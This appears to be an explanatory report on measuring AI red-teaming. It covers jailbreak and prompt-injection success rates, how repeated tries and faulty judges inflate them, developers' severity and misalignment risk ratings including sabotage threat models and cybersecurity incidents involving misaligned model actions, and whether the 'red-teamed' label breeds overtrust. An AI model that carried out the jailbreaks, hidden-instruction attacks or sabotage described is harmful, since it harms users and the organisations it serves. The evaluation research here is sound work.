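A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is 20% whether each request gets one try or 49. Now suppose every request has a 20% chance of succeeding on each try. The single-try rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is above 99.9%. The change in the real experiment was less extreme. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it gave more of them some chance of succeeding, and those small chances added up over repeated tries.

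Repeating an unaltered request many times can succeed about as often as an elaborate attack. Chu, Liu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaking methods on eight models, giving each method about 50 tries per request but the baseline, the unaltered request, only one. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same 160 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests were judged to have succeeded at least once. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But anyone who reports a best-of-50 success rate for a new attack should first show that it beats sending the unaltered request 50 times.

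### Requests that break no rule

An ASR can also mislead if the supposedly harmful requests aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI providers, ten for each of 16 categories. For political activities, which OpenAI explicitly banned, they reported that the most successful attack worked more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the policy probably in force at the time. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one request, was borderline for seven and was clearly allowed for two. Many of the requests ask only whether a model *can* do something, such as draft policy proposals for a candidate, so a model can reply "yes, tell me more" without drafting anything. The one clear violation asks how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages.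 Llama 3 refused it in the sample answers that Chu and colleagues published.

The adult content category has the same fault. For example, one of its requests is for tips on using adult dating apps. In some categories, 80% to 94% of the requests counted as successes without any jailbreak, which is less alarming if many of them were permitted questions.

Sorting the requests also required judgement, and another team might classify some of the seven borderline cases differently. So many borderline cases suggest that nobody had defined a violation before counting began. The problem also affects comparisons between topics. If the requests about adult content are easier than those about hate speech, a higher ASR for adult content doesn't show that the model is worse at handling it.

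### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Even if the requests are sound and every system gets one try at each, the judge can miss real successes or mark failures as successes. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as successes.

Let *a* be the true success rate. Real successes make up a share *a* of the answers, and the judge marks a fraction TPR of them as successes. Real failures make up the remaining 1 − *a*, and the judge wrongly marks a fraction FPR of those as successes. Adding the two gives the ASR that the tester should expect:

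expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems appear different. In their example, half the attacks on each system really succeed (*a* = 0.5), and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The results for 100 answers from each system are as follows.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes marked as successes | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
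| Real failures marked as successes | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Judge's mistakes in total | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |

System B looks 14 points worse because the judge's mistakes on its answers are mostly false alarms, while those on system A's answers are more often misses. A tester who knows both error rates for each system can rearrange the formula and recover the true rate:

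*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.5 for both systems. But measuring the error rates requires human labels for each system and each attack, since some attacks produce garbled answers that confuse a judge. The Microsoft team found that jailbreaking studies rarely report these error rates.

In practice, judges' accuracy does vary between systems. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, whose results Chouldechova and colleagues cite, found that both of their judges often mislabeled one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. They also used two judges to score an attack on two other Claude models. With a rule-based judge, the attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the order was reversed, at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

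### How often real judges are wrong

Early jailbreaking studies counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't begin with a stock refusal. Most researchers now use a language model as the judge, either one trained for the job or a general model given instructions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tests six common judging methods on the same two sets of human-labelled answers.

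The best method, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on a set of 400 answers, and it wrongly marked 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. JADES's developers also built that set, so both may reflect the same assumptions about what counts as success. But JADES also ranked first on the other set, which came from the developers of a competing method.

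That second set contains 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, and people had marked 73 as successful attacks. The labels from the JailbreakBench benchmark's judge matched the human labels on 85.5% of the answers, not much better than the 78% it would have scored by marking every answer as a failure. More than a third of the answers it marked as successes were failures according to the human labels. Mu's figures imply about 30 false alarms and 18 misses. These errors partly cancel out, so the judge's overall ASR would have been about 26%, compared with 22% from the human labels. With a different attack, the errors might not cancel out.

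Poorly chosen judges can do far worse. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 human-labelled answers. One was the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful answers, and the other three were small general models given a short set of instructions. The last column below shows the ASR each judge would have produced, calculated from Gao's results.

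| Judge | Share of harmful answers it caught | Share of its "harmful" marks that were right | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

A developer could report a success rate of 53% or 3% for the same answers. This gap is probably larger than usual, because the general models were small and Gao didn't tune their instructions. The classifier also had an advantage, since the answers came from the set its developers had used to check it.

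### More tries, more false alarms

Under a best-of-many rule, false alarms accumulate just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent, there is a 98% chance that it will flag at least one of 392 harmless answers. The tester would then record a success even though the model never gave a harmful answer. Some of the 83% that the Microsoft team got by repeating plain requests could be errors of this kind.

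In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in real attacks. They collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automated judge had marked as harmful. One attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 versions of a request, each with small random changes. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before they corrected for false alarms, and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

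Their title refers to a broader finding that four well-known judges did little better than chance. This finding applies only to difficult cases, because the researchers labelled only answers that one judge had already flagged. That removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge would get right. The result is therefore compatible with the roughly 90% agreement Mu found for the better judges on a more ordinary mix of answers.

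The studies also defined success differently. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers that an answer could count as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Some of the judges Mu tested look instead for specific and convincing content. If a model tried to give a recipe for a poison but the recipe was useless, the answer could be a success in one study and a failure in another.

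### Reading a success rate from 2026

Some developers now publish enough detail to show how much an attack's success rate depends on the number of attempts and the setting. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 against prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed on all 200 attempts.

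Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. In the coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, or about 45, spread over 13 scenarios. In the computer-use test, which had 14 scenarios, the attacker succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15, all in one scenario. The rates per attempt were almost the same, but the coding agent had many small weaknesses and the computer-use agent had one larger one, which might be easier to repair.

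To interpret a rate like 0.56%, a reader needs to know at least the following.

| What the reader needs to know | The coding test of Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| The attacker's aim | To make a coding agent obey hidden instructions |
| The attacker | Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, trained on the same 40 scenarios with earlier models as targets |
| The number of goals and tries | 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each |
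| The counting rule | 0.56% of attempts, or 13 of 40 scenarios |
| The version tested | The model with extended thinking, meaning that it reasons at length before acting, and no added safeguards |
| The effect of added safeguards | 0.18% of attempts, or 4 of 40 scenarios, when a filter checked the material the agent read |
| The judge and its error rates | Not given in the account of this test |

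The missing information about the judge matters more when the rate is low. If no attack succeeded, *a* would be zero and the expected ASR would equal the judge's false positive rate. With the 5.8% false positive rate that Mu measured for JADES, a system that never failed would have an expected ASR about ten times as high as 0.56%. This may not be a problem here, since a program can often check directly whether an agent has carried out a hidden instruction, as Anthropic does in its test of web-browsing agents.

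Anthropic considers its tests generous to the attacker, because a real attacker wouldn't know the target system in advance and would risk detection with every attempt. But Shade trained against older models for the coding test, and an attacker who trained against Opus 5 itself might do better. So the 0.56% is neither a forecast of how often attacks will succeed in ordinary use nor an upper limit.

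The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on a test of browsing agents in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. By the 3/*n* rule, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, and the rule doesn't account for attackers who adapt.

Comparisons between developers are harder still, but they can be informative even when test conditions are unequal. On the fixed benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. That difference could only have helped the other models, so it can't explain Opus 5's lead. Similarly, a single attempt against Sol had a 3.1% chance of success, higher than the chance for 15 attempts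 against Opus 5. Comparing one attempt with 15 would normally be unfair, but here the extra attempts put the model that did better at a disadvantage.

The lead applies only to those 1,130 attacks, and it didn't last long. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the same benchmark.

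## Severity ratings and the judgement inside them

An attack success rate counts every successful attack equally, whether the model produced an insult or a working recipe for poison. To decide which failures to fix first, or whether to release the model, someone has to rate the severity of each failure, for example as low or critical.

A severity grade may apply to a single harmful output. In the study of red-teaming instructions by Feffer, Qian and colleagues, a model scored each reply out of ten. Readers can miss such grades when they are part of a rate, as when Pieces Technologies, which sells AI to hospitals, advertised how rarely its product made "severe" errors. A developer may also grade a weakness in a system, such as a jailbreak. That grade depends on how easily other people could use the weakness and what else it would let them do, so one bad reply isn't enough to determine it.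 A developer can also grade the overall risk of releasing a model, which depends on the likely users, the safeguards and any undiscovered weaknesses.

Severity ratings can differ widely for the same events. When Anthropic assessed the severity of the summer's hacking incidents, it stressed that the models' misaligned actions "remained within a narrow scope". But in August it had cited incidents of this kind as its reason for raising its estimate of a much larger risk.

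### Severity, likelihood, exposure and risk

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. Exposure is the number of occasions on which it could happen, and likelihood is the probability that it happens on any one of them. Risk combines all three. The simplest measure of risk is expected harm, the average amount of harm over a period:

expected harm = exposure × likelihood × severity

Suppose a chatbot has two flaws. A jailbreak gets it to help with a serious crime, and a gap in its knowledge sometimes makes it give the wrong dose for a common painkiller. The numbers below are invented, with harm in arbitrary units.

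| | Jailbreak | Wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (harm each time) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Exposure (occasions a year) | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Likelihood of harm on each occasion | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected harm a year | 100 | 5,000 |

The jailbreak is 200 times as severe, but the wrong dose causes 50 times as much expected harm. A team that fixed its most severe findings first would leave the larger source of harm until later.

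The ranking depends on numbers that red teams rarely have. If someone posts the jailbreak online and 500 people try it instead of ten, the two flaws have the same expected harm. A developer might also reasonably prioritize a possible catastrophe over many small harms with the same total, because nobody can undo a catastrophe.

Anthropic uses expected harm in its own reasoning. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* covers sabotage, in which a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to make a later catastrophe more likely. If sabotage raised the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 3%, for example, its expected harm would be half that of the original 2% risk, even if the sabotage hurt nobody directly.

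The second risk report, published on 14 August, breaks the risk from misalignment into three factors: the probability that a harmful kind of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this an "accounting identity". The breakdown is true by definition, but it helps only if someone can measure the factors.

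Press coverage of the report has mixed up these terms. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, wrote that Anthropic had previously given its models a "very low" chance of causing this kind of harm. The label describes risk rather than chance, though the difference matters little when every harm under discussion is a catastrophe. The site made a bigger mistake in calling the category "smaller hazards", because Anthropic rated the potential impact of sabotage nearly as high as that of its other top risks in its February report.

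### From test results to a label

A developer that assigns a risk level starts with evidence, which may include an attack success rate, expert reports and capability test results. People then judge whether the evidence meets a threshold, a written rule about what a model must be able to do to reach a level, and the developer publishes the resulting label.

OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o shows how much detail a severity rating can leave out. At the time, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories, including persuasion. In the text test, people read articles or talked to a chatbot about political topics. GPT-4o's material was no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. Under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance, the rating for text "marginally" crossed from low into medium.

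The voice test had more than 3,800 participants. GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips recorded by people, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with people. After a week, the effects had almost vanished. OpenAI rated voice as low risk.

OpenAI combined these results in the card under the heading "Persuasion Score: Medium". It also rated the whole model at the level of its highest-scoring category, so one borderline result in text made GPT-4o a medium-risk model. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, observes that in ordinary reading "the category may travel more easily than the qualification". Using the highest score is sensible when deciding whether to release a model, since one dangerous ability can be enough to cause a disaster, but the resulting label summarizes the evidence poorly. A reader who saw only "medium" might assume that GPT-4o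 was more persuasive than people, which neither test found overall.

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels from its scale and stopped tracking persuasion under this framework, so GPT-4o's rating has no direct equivalent on the new scale. The remaining levels are high and critical. Samadi explains that a model that reaches the high threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the critical threshold needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers the test results, but the decision also reflects "holistic judgement" about all the evidence and how reliable the tests are.

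Anthropic depends on judgement too. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold the company then used for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

### How uncertainty raised a rating

Anthropic's February report rated four catastrophic risks. It described the risks from sabotage and from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risk from novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The same summary then described all four risks as "low". It therefore used "low" both for the rating one step above "very low" and as a general term that included "very low".

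METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and found that its argument did not adequately support its conclusion. METR assessed the argument's rigour separately from whether it agreed with the conclusion. A single risk label cannot show that distinction, although a badly argued rating may still be right.

Anthropic's label for misalignment risk stayed the same for months while the risk itself rose. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The system card for Claude Mythos 5 gave the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the main text until Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. In July, Anthropic still rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low".

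In August, Anthropic raised the overall misalignment rating to "low". In the report, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". It added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The Next Web concluded that the company had raised the rating because of uncertainty, not new evidence.

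That contrast is too sharp, because new evidence can make an estimate less certain without changing the most likely value. Suppose a company puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000. An incident then persuades it that there is a 10% chance that its reasoning is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. The new estimate is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

or about 1 in 900. The most likely figure is still 1 in 10,000, but the expected harm is eleven times as high. Anthropic didn't publish a calculation like this, but it shows how uncertainty alone can justify a higher rating.

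Mowshowitz thinks the earlier label of "very low" was wrong for a simpler reason. The report assigns a low risk to deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a hidden flaw that someone plants during training. The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it can't be very low. He would be inclined to call it medium. He also finds the conclusion "kind of vibey" because he doubts that any strict definition separates the three levels.

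Anthropic's staff also disagreed about whether to raise the rating. The company asked Mythos 5 to review the draft, gave it access to internal documents and messages, and published the review. According to the review, the decision to raise it "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

News reports led with the change in rating. Axios' headline, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), matches the new rating, and the article mentions the incidents. But someone who reads only the headline might think that Anthropic had measured an increase in danger, when it had mainly become less sure of its earlier estimate.

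The same report changed a biological risk rating for a different reason. Anthropic had found that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its platforms for human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Because Anthropic had been wrong about the safeguards, it revised its February rating from "very low" to "low", though the models' abilities had not changed.

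A search of the exchanges flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red teaming, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. So the February rating was wrong about the safeguards, but the company found no sign that anyone had exploited the gap.

### The biology threshold for Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines both thresholds.

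A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons whose effects could be at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute" for rare experts, so that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates could design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred specialists it would otherwise need.

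The November judgement therefore means that Anthropic does not believe Mythos 5.2 can replace those specialists, not that the model is harmless in biology. Anthropic had already judged that the previous version, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. A model can also help experts considerably without replacing them.

That last possibility matters because Anthropic had changed the threshold in May 2026. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant groups. Anthropic said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepted in the August report that its models may give such groups significant help, but found that they do not meet the new threshold. On a plain reading, those models might have crossed the old one. A reader who compares "not crossed" in 2025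 with "not crossed" in November 2026 is therefore comparing two different tests. Mowshowitz considers the replacement of experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

The judgement also depends on how well the testers brought out the model's abilities. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and found that most of Anthropic's case rested on red teaming by experts and non-experts, in which the model failed to show good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. These are null results from capability tests, so better prompts or tools might reveal more. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May. Anthropic held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and it concedes in its policy that it can't specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model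 has crossed a threshold.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The label also doesn't show how far a model is from the threshold, so a model just short of CB-2 would get the same label as one far below it.

### What happened to the severity score for software

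Computer security has had a standard severity score for about two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. The best-known part is the base score, which reflects how hard a flaw is to exploit and how much damage an attacker could do to a system's secrecy, accuracy or availability. Flaws that score 9 or above are rated critical, and those from 7 to 8.9 are rated high.

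The base score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and how important the affected machine is, so the same flaw gets the same score on a forgotten test computer as in a hospital's records system. Users can adjust for both with optional measures, but many organisations have used the base score alone to decide what to fix. In 2019, for example, the US government ordered federal agencies to fix flaws in systems exposed to the internet within 15 days if they were rated critical and within 30 days if they were rated high.

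In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute argued that CVSS describes technical severity, while the people using it want to know the risk to them or how quickly to respond. They also objected that CVSS assigned numbers to ordered categories such as "low" and "high" and put them into a formula, without adequately justifying the numbers or the formula. The order of the categories doesn't show how much worse "high" is than "low".

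In its 2019 guide to version 3.1, FIRST stated that CVSS measures severity, not risk. Version 4, released in November 2023, made the distinction part of the score's name. A base score alone is called CVSS-B. A score that also accounts for threats, such as whether attackers have a working exploit, is called CVSS-BT, and one that accounts for the user's own systems as well is called CVSS-BTE. FIRST also replaced the old formula with a method based on experts' rankings of groups of flaws.

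Version 4 answered much of the criticism, but a label like CVSS-B helps only readers who know what the letters mean. Even a full CVSS-BTE score doesn't estimate the probability of an attack. FIRST's separate Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

### Scoring flaws in AI

No scale for AI flaws is as well established as CVSS is for software. Microsoft has published its own severity categories for vulnerabilities in AI systems. OWASP, a non-profit that writes security guidance, has been developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System for AI agents. It starts from a CVSS score and adjusts it for features of the agent such as autonomy and access to tools.

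CVSS works reasonably well for AI flaws that resemble ordinary security holes. In 2025, Microsoft scored EchoLeak, a flaw that could let an outsider extract private data from its Copilot assistant by sending an email, at 9.3. But CVSS doesn't suit a case where a chatbot explains how to make a poison, because the attacker doesn't steal, alter or shut down anything on the system. Jailbreaks are also hard to score because one may work only once in fifty attempts, and its severity may change when the developer puts the same safeguard on a more capable model.

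### The case for coarse levels

Despite these problems, a coarse severity level can still be useful alongside the evidence. Someone has to decide whether to release the model, and that decision has few possible answers, so a coarse level can be enough. Coarse levels also avoid the false precision of a score like 7.1 when experts can't reliably tell it from a 6.8, and they make it easier for outsiders to check whether a developer did what it had promised to do at a given level.

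These advantages are greatest when each level leads to a particular action. In 2019, Spring and several colleagues presented an alternative to CVSS that uses a series of questions to lead users to a decision, such as deferring a repair or making it immediately. OpenAI similarly requires safeguards when a model reaches its high threshold. Anthropic's policy ties protections to CB-1 and CB-2, but its table of thresholds and protections doesn't give different consequences for "low" and "very low", so a change from one to the other is harder to interpret than a crossed threshold.

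A threshold constrains a developer only if the developer keeps to it. Mowshowitz expects that if a leading developer's model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects developers to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically fell short. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules in response to good evidence, but wants the bar for doing so to be much higher, especially when a model is awaiting release.

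## Whether the shared name causes overtrust

A risk label such as "low" doesn't show how good the argument behind it was, and the name "red teaming" doesn't even show what the testers did. Critics worry that this leads people to trust AI systems too much. Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. The name covers activities that support different conclusions.
2. Summaries often give the name without saying which activity took place.
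3. Readers then assume the strongest meaning, roughly that experts attacked the system and it held.
4. That assumption changes what readers decide, such as whether to buy, approve or rely on the system.

If all four are true, the shared name causes overtrust, which is more confidence in a system than the evidence supports. But if readers skip over the name or dismiss it as advertising, it is imprecise but does little harm.

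CSET made a version of this argument after its workshop on AI testing, saying that red teaming indicates how a model might fail, but "that indicator is often treated as a guarantee". Its example is "we will red-team this AI model for safety". The speaker means that testers will try to measure how safe the model is, but listeners often hear a promise that it will be safe after testing. CSET drew on a workshop, not a survey, and doesn't say which listeners make this mistake or how often.

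The listeners are partly right. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes a cycle in which developers train a model to behave as people prefer, look for gaps by red teaming, and then train it again on the prompts that got through. This probably makes the model harder to misuse, but it is a mistake to conclude that the model is safe. Spelda and Stritecky compare the problem to testing ordinary software. Even a simple program has too many possible paths through its code for anyone to run them all, so testers have to predict how the untested paths will behave from the tested ones. Those predictions depend on an assumption about where the errors lie, which testers can't check by testing.

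Feffer and colleagues made the harsher charge in 2024 that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much. The misunderstanding CSET describes could arise even if everyone is honest, whereas "theater" implies a show put on for an audience. Feffer and colleagues didn't consider the tests worthless, but even a useful test can become theater if a company cites it as proof of something the test didn't cover.

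### One name for the team, several for the results

The first step of the argument is the best supported. People use "red teaming" both for testing what a model can do without its safeguards and for testing whether those safeguards work, but the first kind of test provides almost no evidence about how well the safeguards work.

According to CSET, some red-teamers and researchers defend the broad usage, arguing that the work doesn't always have to be adversarial because the term has come to cover safety testing as well as security testing. One name also has practical advantages. Biologists, security engineers and specialists in abusive content can share a budget, a manager and a list of findings, and one group's results can guide another's tests. If the biologists find that a model can troubleshoot a dangerous experiment, the people attacking its safeguards know what to try to extract. If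 each activity had its own department, nobody might be responsible for a problem that falls between two of them.

These are good reasons to use one name for a team, but not for its results. A hospital can run all its scanners from one imaging department, but a surgeon will still want to know whether a patient had an X-ray or an MRI. The broad name also mostly benefits colleagues, who can ask each other what a test involved, while it might mislead people who read about the results in a press release and can't ask.

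CSET considers some ambiguity natural in a practice that is still developing, especially one that borrowed its vocabulary from fields that don't closely match AI. That may excuse the developers, but readers still have to deal with the ambiguity.

The second step, that summaries leave out what the testers did, is supported by examples, such as the phrase "internal and external red-teaming" in OpenAI's description of the work on GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI's longer documents often explain which version the testers used and what they were looking for, so how much the omission matters depends on how much people read. Readers can usually find out whether the safeguards were on from the full system card, but usually not from the announcement alone.

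Researchers could get better evidence than examples by sampling product announcements, sales documents and news stories that mention red teaming, and counting how many state the aim of the test, the version tested and the effort spent. The share that do might be rising, since developers now more often write "automated red-teaming" or "external red-teaming".

Some details are missing for reasons other than the shared name. CSET points out that companies have understandable reasons to keep test details private, including the risk of showing attackers how the companies look for weaknesses. With a more precise name, readers would know what kind of test took place, but not how thorough it was.

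### What people read into "privacy policy"

Whether readers assume the strongest meaning of "red teaming" is a question about psychology, and the closest long-running evidence concerns another phrase, "privacy policy." A privacy policy is a legal document in which a company describes what it does with people's data. The company may promise to keep the data confidential or state that it will share the data widely.

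In 2014, the Pew Research Center asked American internet users whether it was true or false that a company with a privacy policy keeps everything it learns about its users confidential. The statement is false, but 52% answered "true", as EPIC's *Internet Privacy Public Opinion* (2014) reports. In a similar 2003 survey, 57% made the same mistake.

Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2018), in *Persistent Misperceptions*, tracked the misunderstanding through surveys from 2003 to 2015 and concluded that Americans had misplaced confidence in the label "privacy policy". Joseph Turow also tested a narrower claim, that a site with a privacy policy won't share a visitor's information without permission, and reported in *Let's Retire the Phrase 'Privacy Policy'* that a majority of Americans believed this too. He told the Pew Research Center that many people don't read the policies and "simply look at the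 label", which they take to mean that the policy protects their privacy.

These surveys make the third step plausible. The questions were about privacy policies in general, so respondents had little to base their answers on except the name and their existing beliefs. The mistake also lasted for more than a decade, even though people had many chances to read an actual policy.

However, the 52% figure shows widespread ignorance of what a privacy policy does, not that half the public firmly believed the wrong thing. If everyone had guessed, about half would have answered "true", and people answering surveys tend to agree with statements they are unsure about.

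The surveys also didn't test another name for comparison. Turow has suggested "How We Use Your Data" as a more accurate title, according to the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group. If respondents had been just as wrong about a document with that title, the words "privacy policy" would not be the cause of their error. People might assume that the law forbids companies to share their data, whatever the document is called.

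"Privacy policy" also names what people think it protects, while "red-teamed" has no obvious meaning to someone outside the field, who might skip it or even think it sounds like a problem. The misreading is more likely when "red-teamed" appears in a sentence about safety, as it does in CSET's example.

### Experiments on AI certification labels

Experiments on certification labels can test the fourth step, which is that a short statement about checking changes what people are willing to do. A certification label states that a system has met certain criteria, usually after an outside body has examined it. This is a stronger claim than "red-teamed", which normally comes from the developer and implies no standard.

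Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, chosen to match the population by age and gender. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendation, and rated both from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced a real Swiss label for digital services and asked participants to rate both uses again as if the AI had earned the label.

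Average trust in the high-stakes systems rose from 49 to 58, and in the low-stakes systems from 67 to 73. Willingness to use them rose by eight and five points respectively. The standardised effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.51, which the researchers describe as small to medium. But no control group rated the systems twice without a label. Participants had also just answered several questions about the label, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected and raised their scores to match.

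de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the first of these problems by randomly assigning people to see a label or not. In their first study, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system called MyJob to screen candidates. Those who saw a label for "trustworthy AI" rated the system's competence 0.95 points higher on a seven-point scale, and their intention to use it 1.10 points higher.

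The second study, with 232 people, compared no label with two versions of the label. The simple version raised trust in the system's competence by 2.06 points, and a version that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by 2.63. The list explained what the label stood for but contained no test results for MyJob. Extra detail can apparently increase confidence even when none of it is specific to the system, so a longer description of a red-teaming exercise wouldn't necessarily make readers more careful.

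The third study is the most informative. It had 846 participants, recruited to match the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity, and each rated two systems. One group saw a label on one of the two systems, and the other group saw no labels. The researchers told both groups that such labels existed and said so when a system didn't have one. The averages below use the same seven-point scale.

| | Group that saw one label | Group that saw no label |
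|---|---|---|
| Trust in the competence of system 1 (labelled for the first group only) | 5.06 | 4.27 |
| Intention to use system 1 | 4.04 | 3.40 |
| Trust in the competence of system 2 (never labelled) | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Intention to use system 2 | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The label raised trust in the first system's competence by about two thirds of a standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary between people. It also lowered trust in the unlabelled system by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. If "red-teamed" worked the same way, a developer that left it out would look worse, even if its tests were just as thorough.

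The third study used the same detailed label as the second, and for MyJob it found an effect of about 0.8 points on trust in competence, less than a third of the earlier figure. The later figure is probably closer to the truth, because the first two samples came from social media and direct messages, and many participants were students. The researchers also say they randomised the order of the two systems, so half of the people in the label group would have rated the unlabelled system before they saw the labelled one. This makes it harder to explain how the label lowered their trust.

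The stakes made no detectable difference to how strongly people responded to the label, whether the AI recommended music or screened job applicants. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people may treat a label as a quick sign of credibility and assume that whoever awarded it took the risks into account. Scharowski and colleagues, however, found somewhat larger effects when the stakes were high.

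### Trust and overtrust

None of these results shows overtrust. The systems were imaginary, so there was no correct amount of trust to compare with the participants' answers. Pfeuffer (2026) notes that how trustworthy an AI seems can differ from how trustworthy it is. In the third study, participants who saw the label also read that a panel of experts had verified that the system met certain criteria, so it was reasonable for them to trust it more.

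The twelve interviews that Scharowski and colleagues held before their survey provide better evidence of misreading. The Swiss label has four groups of criteria. Eleven interviewees indicated that the official definition of security covered what they had in mind, but only two did for "fair user interaction". That group includes equal treatment of users and a ban on price discrimination based on their data, but "fair" could mean many other things.

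The interviewees also noticed that the label didn't cover how often the AI gave correct answers, and some warned that without such figures it could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns, but average trust still went up. So people can notice that a label is incomplete and still trust the system more.

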